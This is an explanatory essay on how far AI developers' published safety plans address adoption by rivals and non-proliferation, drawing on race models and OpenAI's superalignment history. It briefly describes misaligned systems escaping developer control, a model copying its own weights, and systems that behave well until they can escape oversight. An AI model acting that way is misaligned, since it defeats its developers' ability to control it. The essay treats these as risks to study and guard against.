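# How far AI developers' published safety plans cover adoption by others and non-proliferation

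## What has to happen after one developer can build safe AI?

Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have published plans for making much more capable systems without causing a catastrophe. Most of the detail is technical, such as how to train a system, check what it has learned, and protect it from theft. Independent researchers have also published plans, some of which depend on an agreement between governments and others on little more than a few worried employees. The plans vary widely in how much they cover outside the company that builds the system. This matters because a method that makes one company's AI safe doesn't by itself make anyone else's safe.

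Suppose a company has trained an AI system that does most intellectual work better than human experts, and has found a method that makes the system do what the company intends, even on tasks whose results no human can check. Four rivals are between three and nine months behind. One would copy the method immediately. Another thinks the danger is exaggerated. To adopt the method, a third would have to delay a product its investors are waiting for. The fourth is backed by a government that wants the system as soon as possible. The leading company has done everything its technical plan required, but within a year there may be five such systems, only two of them using the method.

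All five companies are *frontier developers*, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The leader's method concerns *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. A *technical solution* is a method that lets a developer build a safe and very capable AI system, whether through alignment alone or with other safeguards such as monitoring.

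After one developer can build safe AI, making the world safe takes two more steps, adoption and non-proliferation. *Adoption* means that the other developers able to build comparable systems use a working safety method. *Non-proliferation* means keeping dangerous AI systems, or the tools and knowledge to build them, from actors who would not make or use them safely. Adoption mostly involves a handful of companies the leading developer already knows, while non-proliferation also covers actors it doesn't know about, such as a thief who copies the finished system or a start-up that can afford to build its own a few years later.

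The two steps can conflict. Other developers will adopt a safety method faster if the leader explains it to everyone, but some safety methods also make systems more useful, and explaining those helps people build powerful systems. The familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counted the technique as safety research and acknowledged that it also generates economic value.

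Whether rivals adopt the method depends partly on its *safety cost*, often called the alignment tax, which is the extra money or time the method requires and any performance lost by using it. How long the leader can delay for safety depends on its *lead time*, which is how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stood still. If the method adds four months of testing to each new system and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader loses its lead by using the method unless that rival uses it too.

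### The alignment problem and the deployment problem

The standard for comparing the plans comes from *Racing through a minefield* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky distinguished the alignment problem, the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as intended, from the deployment problem, which is political and strategic. In later essays he defined the two problems more precisely. The *initial alignment problem* is to build the first AI systems that are both very powerful (roughly human-level) and safe. The *deployment problem* is to reduce the risk that someone deploys dangerous systems even though the basic technology for building safe ones exists.

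Karnofsky's picture was of a race through a minefield in which a single mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. A company that hurries may set off the mine itself, and a company that waits may watch a less cautious one do it. His hope was that cautious actors would collectively be able to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. He listed six kinds of work that might help:

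- alignment research;
- threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to others;
- avoiding races, for instance through deals or mergers between companies;
- selective sharing of information, so that safety techniques travel widely while a system's *weights* (the trained parameters that make it work) stay secret;
- global monitoring, led by states, to find dangerous projects and stop them;
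- defensive deployment, which means using safe systems once they exist to protect against unsafe ones, for example by finding and patching security holes.

Only the first of these is the search for a technical solution. Demonstrating the danger and avoiding races mainly serve adoption, monitoring mainly serves non-proliferation, and selective sharing serves both. Defensive deployment doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since it limits the harm from systems that have spread anyway. Karnofsky doubted that ordinary commercial incentives would produce many of these activities.

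How much work remains once a technical solution exists depends heavily on how much extra effort safety takes. Karnofsky thought that a method which took little extra effort, and which kept working for systems far beyond human ability, could lead to a world where aligned systems heavily outnumber misaligned ones. He considered such a method unlikely to arrive soon. Even if safe systems took only about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, he found the situation nerve-wracking, because so many different players might try to build systems without putting in the extra 10%.

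This division may not hold, because it assumes a period in which safe, roughly human-level systems exist and rivals are still catching up. Some people expect AI to become so powerful so quickly that developers will face the harder version of the alignment problem without first having aligned human-level systems to help them. Karnofsky thought this plausible but saw no reason to put its probability above 50%.

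A technical solution may also go out of date. Karnofsky treated keeping AI aligned as it passes human level as part of the deployment problem. The company in the example might therefore need a new method for its next system while it was still persuading rivals to use the current one.

The three steps also don't have to come in order. Anthropic allowed for a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. Its role would then be to provide evidence of this and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In that case, non-proliferation would have to succeed without a technical solution to offer anyone in return.

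Karnofsky is not neutral. He now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and he has disclosed that his wife is its co-founder and president. He also assumes that cautious developers should probably keep building powerful systems because incautious ones will end up ahead otherwise, a premise that suits the company. He has called support for a careful AI company the trickiest of the measures he favours and the one with the most potential for harm. A reader can reject that premise and keep the division, because the deployment problem exists whether or not careful companies keep building powerful systems.

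### The plans and their standing

The earliest of the plans is Anthropic's essay of 8 March 2023, which explains why the company exists and how it chooses its research. Anthropic expected that if making AI safe turned out to be hard but possible, its main contribution would be identifying the risks and finding and propagating "safe ways to train powerful AI systems". Of these tasks, only propagating concerns adoption by others. Anthropic also wrote that it had little attachment to its plans, which it likened to short-term bets, so the essay is better evidence of its outlook in 2023 than of anything it promised.

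OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike, then head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, followed on 5 July 2023. It announced a new team and invited people to join. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Leike and Sutskever wrote that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance, but designing those was not the team's job.

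In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, a personal essay on what Anthropic or a similarly placed developer would need to accomplish. He shared it with permission, but said that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. The essay is much more detailed than Anthropic's own 2023 essay but has much less authority.

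Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) discusses measures against severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its illustrative example is a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers call the paper a roadmap rather than a solution, and they leave governance outside its scope. They say it most resembles Anthropic's 2023 discussion, but with more weight on robust training, monitoring and security. They describe OpenAI as having concentrated on automating alignment research, which they themselves see as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main aim.

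The three companies also publish *safety frameworks*, policies that tie levels of AI capability to the safeguards they say they will apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. According to Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, such policies often consider catastrophic cyberattacks and catastrophic harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since a framework sets out what a company says it will do, it is fairer to hold the company to it than to a blog post or a staff member's essay.

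Outside the companies, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025, a forecast scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted possible plans by the political will they require, from strong international cooperation down to a small team with little support inside its own company.

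Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, then wrote *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about what ought to happen. Its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, though they say it is plausible enough to aim for. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group is a nonprofit (Axios, *First look*, 2026) and has no power to carry out what it proposes. Greenblatt is a named author of the scenario, so his tiers and *AI 2040* are not independent opinions.

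These documents were written for different purposes. A recruitment notice need not cover international agreements, and a paper on technical methods can reasonably leave governance to others if it says so, as Shah and colleagues do. A gap in one document is therefore weak evidence that its authors overlooked something, but it counts for more if the same gap appears in everything a company has published. The independent scenarios should not get too much credit for including an international agreement, because a nonprofit gives up very little by writing one into a story, whereas a company that puts a promise in its safety framework may have to delay a product to keep it.

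### Five questions about each plan

The deployment problem is too broad to score a plan against directly. Five narrower questions make the comparison manageable.

1. Who else must act? In the invented case it is at least the four rivals, and perhaps their governments too. For protection against deliberate misuse, Shah and colleagues name all frontier developers, because an attacker can simply switch to whichever system has weaker safeguards. A plan that appeals only to "the community" or "society" leaves the question open.

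2. Why would they? A rival might adopt a safety method because it is cheap, because customers want it, because a law requires it, or because a demonstration has frightened the management. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of critical reading notes, pressed the company on this point. If Anthropic publishes safety work, he asked, will other labs pay any attention, and why? He also found no discussion of incentives in the essay, including Anthropic's own incentives to speed up.

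3. What if they refuse? The leader could carry on regardless, spend its lead time and hope, or ask a government to step in. Karnofsky was prepared to contemplate a good deal here. If a dangerous deployment looked imminent, he thought states might have to use measures ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare or even military attack.

4. What keeps copied or later systems safe? Bowman points out that someone who steals a model's weights thereby disables the developer's safeguards. And a method that all five companies use today protects nobody from a sixth company that reaches the same capability in two years' time, or from a later system on which the method no longer works.

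5. Who enforces it? Karnofsky imagined an organisation, anything from a private nonprofit to an international agency backed by a treaty, that would track AI projects and censure dangerous ones or shut them down. Bowman hoped that by the time AI was broadly superhuman the big decisions would mostly have left Anthropic's hands, and that institutions with democratic legitimacy would be making them. Greenblatt, replying to Bowman, did not think that deferring to the government was enough. He asked for a clear exit plan, meaning a description of the situation in which the company's task would be over and an argument that this situation is acceptable. He also wanted much more effort to go into buying time, including by making coordination and non-proliferation cheaper, for instance through better satellite tracking of data centres.

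## Why can a less careful developer undo a careful one's work?

In the hypothetical case, five comparable systems may exist within a year of the leader's discovery, and three of them don't use its method. Those three can undo the leader's work in different ways, and preventing one may not prevent the others.

The simplest route is for an attacker to switch to a system with weaker safeguards, which is what Shah and colleagues have in mind when they ask all frontier developers to guard against misuse. This kind of misuse depends on the weakest safeguards among the systems capable enough to help, so strengthening the best safeguards changes little. The leading developer's safeguards do protect people until another system is capable enough to help the attacker.

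A rival's own system could also escape, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions, even without an attacker. A company that skips the leader's checks may deploy a system with aims nobody intended, and the damage could reach people who have never dealt with that company. The leader's method can't prevent this if the rival doesn't use it.

Competition can also weaken the leader's own safeguards. The leader would lose its three-month lead if it tested for four months, so its managers may decide that six weeks is enough. Shah and colleagues call technical work only half of the picture. They also want wider agreement on standards, partly to prevent such a race to the bottom.

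### Five developers with a 5% risk each

One developer's care does little to reduce the overall risk when the others don't share it. If each of the five developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid causing one is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. That leaves a 22.6% chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

| Situation | Calculation | Overall risk |
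|---|---|---|
| No developer has the method | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 22.6% |
| Only the leader cuts its risk to 0.5% | 1 − 0.995 × 0.95⁴ | 19.0% |
| The leader does so, and its safe systems also halve the other four's risk | 1 − 0.995 × 0.975⁴ | 10.1% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.5% | 1 − 0.995⁵ | 2.5% |

Making the leader ten times safer cuts the overall risk by less than a fifth, and even a perfectly safe leader would only bring it down to 18.5%. Halving the others' risk reduces the overall risk far more, because it applies to four developers. But to reach 2.5% by defending against the others, the leader's systems would have to prevent nine in ten of the catastrophes those developers would otherwise cause.

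The percentages are only illustrations, and the independence assumption is a big simplification. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so the same flaw could turn up in all of them. In the extreme case, where the five either all fail or all succeed, the overall risk is 5% rather than 22.6%, and it stays at 5% if only the leader fixes its system. If all five adopted the fix, the risk would fall to 0.5%. However, they would then all rely on one method, so any error in the 0.5% estimate would apply to all of them.

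The calculation also covers only one system per developer. If each trains a second system with the same independent 5% risk, the total rises to 40.1%. The calculation also overstates how much the leader's precautions help when attackers can switch between developers' systems, since an attacker needs only one helpful system.

The case for backing one careful company depends heavily on whether the companies that lose the race can still cause a catastrophe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competition under two assumptions, that every developer poses an independent risk or that only the winner does. Applied to the five developers, the second assumption gives very different numbers. The overall risk starts at 5%, and when the leader alone improves, it falls to 4.1% if all five are equally likely to win, or to 1.4% if the leader has an 80% chance of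 winning.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Nobody in this arithmetic reacts to anyone else. Real developers do, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can gain ground by taking fewer precautions. Their model has five ingredients:

- capability (*c*), each team's skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ;
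- safety (*s*), which each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety);
- enmity (*e*), from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster);
- the number of teams (*n*);
- information, meaning whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, which depends only on the winner's safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

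Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nothing about capability, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

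When every team's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to set its own safety at *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. A close runner-up makes the leader less safe even though it never builds anything.

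The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

The figures for μ = 1 are so high because a team that drops every precaution then gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. These figures aren't forecasts, and nobody knows what μ is for real AI development. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk. Less enmity always lowers it, and having fewer teams usually does. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams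 compete.

The surprising result is that ignorance about capabilities is safest. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI projects, but later work weakens the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead in performance almost decides the race. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner affects safety, and finds that races become more dangerous as the loser's effect grows.

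### Does cheaper safety reduce the danger?

An obvious response to these models is to reduce what developers give up by choosing safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* starts with a puzzle about this approach. In it, researchers find a way to align many AI systems that takes few resources, and they tell every relevant company and government. The puzzle is how the systems in use a few years later could be just as risky as before.

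In a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, a safety breakthrough raises the maximum performance a company can reach at each level of safety. The company can keep its old performance and be safer, or build something more powerful at the old level of risk. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety gain. This is *risk compensation*, the same effect by which drivers may respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

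A less careful developer can't undo a careful one's work if companies have no practical way to increase performance. A company already at that limit can't trade extra safety for a more powerful system, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Small advances in safety may therefore do the most good among companies that care little about it, because they are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Among moderately careful companies, only large advances reliably help.

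In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper about competition between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that making a technology somewhat safer can even increase the total risk, because states start to use dangerous versions they would otherwise have left alone. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help, and hostile states reach that level sooner because they need less encouragement to use the dangerous version. For the Trager model, Modeling Cooperation considered such a complete reversal possible but highly unlikely in practice.

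Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single AI company choosing how far to push capabilities. In the simplest version, if the company prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, outside safety work can make the world less likely to survive, because it makes a dangerous project worth attempting. Similarly, if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, since passengers had little to gain from reckless flying. Whether safety work eventually does the same for AI depends on whether more capability stops being worth much to developers, and it's hard to see that happening soon.

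My reading of these models would be fairly gloomy if the offset were always complete.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that faster racing offsets part of the gain from more productive safety research. In this model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of the computing power going to capability research, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the companies speed up and it ends at 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

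In the same model, if one company slows to the pace that would suit all three jointly, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule binding all three to that pace would lower the risk to 6%, so a company acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. In the five-developer arithmetic, the corresponding share is about 18%.

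In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, summed over the whole period) by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership, and a small part from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds. These results depend heavily on Gan's choice of inputs. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

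Economists disagree about whether rivals must undermine a cautious company. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled companies dividing a limited budget between speed and safety. More companies meant more speed and less safety, and companies sometimes raced even when they expected the outcome to be bad, since a rival's catastrophe would hit them anyway. But if a company could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors would slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is small.

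Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identified conditions under which two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of a steadily rising safety level. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the safety level until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress favours restraint, although even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing. Secrecy about unreleased systems makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

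All of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence about behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players whose opponent had just chosen the unsafe option were more likely to choose it themselves, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest statistical models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

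That fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but it deserves some caution. Neither of the experiment's preregistered hypotheses was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The findings about opponents came from later exploratory analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the company's rivals.

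### When one careful developer might be enough

In Karnofsky's hopeful case, safe systems heavily outnumber unsafe ones and help defend against them, so not every developer has to be careful. Halving the other developers' risk in the arithmetic above represents this kind of defence, and it nearly halves the overall risk.

Greater numbers help defenders only where they can keep up with attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that they often can't. A pathogen can spread while researchers are still working on a treatment, and operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is in a much better position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns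 that building AI for defence can speed up attacks, since the same capabilities can be used for both. It is less clear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cybersecurity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that favour defenders and nine that favour attackers, without trying to decide between them.

Defence by safe systems therefore works if defenders get capable systems early, can install fixes on equipment that other people own, and can do so before an attack. Browsers can meet these conditions, but power stations may not, and a vaccine also has to reach people. Defence also does little to reduce competitive pressure, and may increase it if the leading developer has to protect others using computing power it could have used to stay ahead.

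A large capability gap might make the less careful developer harmless for a while. Jensen and colleagues found that a big enough subsidy for one developer could push the chance of a safe outcome towards 100%, because its rivals would become practically unable to compete and it could concentrate on safety. A small subsidy could make matters worse. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, a state far behind gives up on using risky technology to win, but a hostile state that is only somewhat behind cuts corners, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which pausing is rational for the frontrunner but the laggard still gains by racing to close the gap.

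A developer that gives up on winning the race may still finish later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that keeps developing after the leader has finished, catches up partly by using the leader's ideas, and poses dangers of its own. The follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. That rate is assumed rather than measured, but it illustrates why winning the race needn't end the danger. The follower stays harmless only if the gap lasts, or if somebody uses the time before it closes to put defences or enforceable rules in place.

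A cheap method might also spread without any pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In a market like that, extra sales can cover the cost of a safety method.

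Market pressure for safety works best when customers can see the difference. They will notice an assistant that deletes their files, but are much less likely to notice one that behaves well every day and would misbehave only if it had a real chance of escaping control. Demand for reliability may therefore spread methods that fix the first problem and neglect the second. Developers also have to keep the extra safety instead of using it up by building more powerful systems. And market pressure does not affect someone running a stolen copy, who has no customers to lose.

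## How far did OpenAI's superalignment plan reach beyond OpenAI?

OpenAI's superalignment plan of July 2023 was aimed at finding a technical solution and covered very little on adoption or non-proliferation. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned other developers, the wider research community and governance in three places, none longer than two sentences. It didn't discuss what would happen if a rival took no notice. OpenAI has discussed rivals more directly elsewhere, both before and after the announcement.

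### An AI system to do the alignment research

The methods OpenAI used to align its models in 2023 relied on people supervising them. Leike and Sutskever expected those methods to fail for systems much smarter than humans, because people wouldn't be able to judge such systems' work reliably. They proposed to build an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and have it do most of the work. The plan had four stages:

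1. Train the researcher on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Other AI systems would help with the evaluation (*scalable oversight*), and the team would study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
2. Validate the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the techniques catch the worst kinds of misalignment.
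4. Run the researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger and stronger systems.

Leike explained the reasoning to the podcast host Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the team's tasks, which could multiply its research output by ten to a thousand. The first automated researcher would work out how to align a better version of itself, rather than superintelligence directly, and that version would do the same for the next. Leike didn't know what the eventual solution would look like and didn't think anyone else did.

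Filan raised the objection that a system creative enough and good enough at planning to solve alignment problems might already be dangerous, in which case the hard part of alignment would come before the system could help. Leike thought only experience could settle this. He expected that people could break the research into small tasks that didn't require an AI with long-term goals. Developers could also compare a model's usefulness with its ability to do dangerous things, such as copying its own weights elsewhere on the internet.

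For other developers, the most important part of the interview is about how much performance a model loses when it is made safer. Leike pointed out that a chatbot that is better aligned but seems less capable will struggle in the market. An automated researcher doesn't have to compete in the market, so OpenAI could accept a large loss of performance to make it trustworthy. This is a good reason to think performance loss wouldn't keep OpenAI from completing the first stage of the plan, but it doesn't help with adoption, because whatever method the researcher finds has to go into products that do compete. The researcher might find a method that reduces performance only slightly, but OpenAI set no target for this in its announcement.

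An automated researcher could also speed up the race. Leike accepted that a system able to do alignment research could help build a more capable successor. He said that large training runs take months, during which the system would be available for alignment work. He also argued that if automation helped alignment and capability research equally, alignment would gain more because far fewer people work on it. But each company decides how to divide its automated researchers between the two fields, and a rival or someone who steals the system could assign all of them to capability research.

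### Rivals, researchers and governance in the announcement

Leike and Sutskever called for "new institutions for governance", which a rival would presumably have to obey, but they did not specify in the announcement what powers these institutions would have or who would set them up.

The passage on sharing comes closer to a plan for adoption. OpenAI intended to "share the fruits of this effort broadly" and regarded "contributing" to the safety of "non-OpenAI models" as an important part of its work. This would make a difference only if a rival trusted the results and accepted the burden of applying them. If "contributing" meant more than publishing papers, the rival might also have to let OpenAI's researchers work with its models. A rival could refuse all of this without losing anything. The announcement also didn't say how OpenAI would handle sharing methods that make systems more capable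 as well as safer.

The footnote is more useful than either passage because it sets a standard outside the company. It defined success as including evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem has been solved, and a rival's engineers belong to that community. In the hypothetical race with four rivals, a convincing case might persuade the company that thinks the danger is exaggerated. It would have less effect on the company whose investors are waiting for a product, or the one with an impatient government behind it, because researchers rarely set launch dates.

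The team also hoped, in the footnote, that if it couldn't reach a very high level of confidence, its findings would let OpenAI and the community plan appropriately. That fallback is for research that doesn't work, which is a separate problem from a rival refusing to use successful research.

### The proposal for an international inspector

OpenAI's leaders had thought about the world beyond OpenAI. Six weeks before the announcement, Sutskever had signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It listed three things the world would need, and the superalignment team took on the third, the technical ability to make superintelligence safe.

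Altman, Brockman and Sutskever put coordination among the leading developers first on the list and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced systems grows each year.

They also wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find projects. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the authority might later require, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

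The post goes much further than the July announcement, because it names who must act and gives an agency some powers to use against a developer that refuses. But it doesn't explain how the agency would get those powers over a company in a country that doesn't take part, or why the leading developers would agree to a speed limit while they were racing.

The three men also argued that stopping superintelligence would be very hard, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers keeps growing. A halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They offered this as a reason for OpenAI to build superintelligence, but falling costs also make inspection harder, since more developers cross any fixed threshold and the agency has to find all of them. Still, a developer has less reason to hide under inspection than under a ban, because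 it may continue working.

OpenAI still broadly holds this position. Altman repeated the call for something like an IAEA at a summit in India, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. However, a policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published five days earlier listed international governance bodies among the "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering for the future. The company's immediate requests were for American legislation.

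### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made its most demanding promise about rivals earlier, in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

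OpenAI would have to give up a great deal to do this, which makes it a more serious promise than an offer to share research. It would also reduce the overall risk. In the example of five developers with a 5% risk each, the overall risk is 19.0% if only the leader has the safety method. If one rival then gives up its own system and joins the leader, the risk falls to 14.7%. That is a slightly bigger reduction than the leader achieved by making its own system ten times safer.

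However, the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind and the leading project is careful. It places no obligation on companies chasing OpenAI, and it leaves OpenAI free to keep racing if a careless company is ahead. OpenAI also decides which projects count as value-aligned. Even so, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

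It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles for the company and omits the promise. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment, but Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in late June. In the principles, Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the original promise because it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing, and it specifies neither what would trigger the cooperation nor which developers OpenAI would work with.

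In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. The document doesn't mention the promise with the two-year trigger, though a promise that large seems like a natural place to start. The omission matters more now that the trigger is no longer a remote possibility. At the summit in India, Altman said early versions of true superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. If OpenAI is that close, a careful rival at a similar level might be too.

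### What happened to the 20%

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just left the company, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the superalignment team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team got its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

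Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike and Saunders, a former employee, supported his general account under their own names. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The team published some of its work, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. OpenAI therefore partly kept its promise to share results, although the team had hoped to have more to share.

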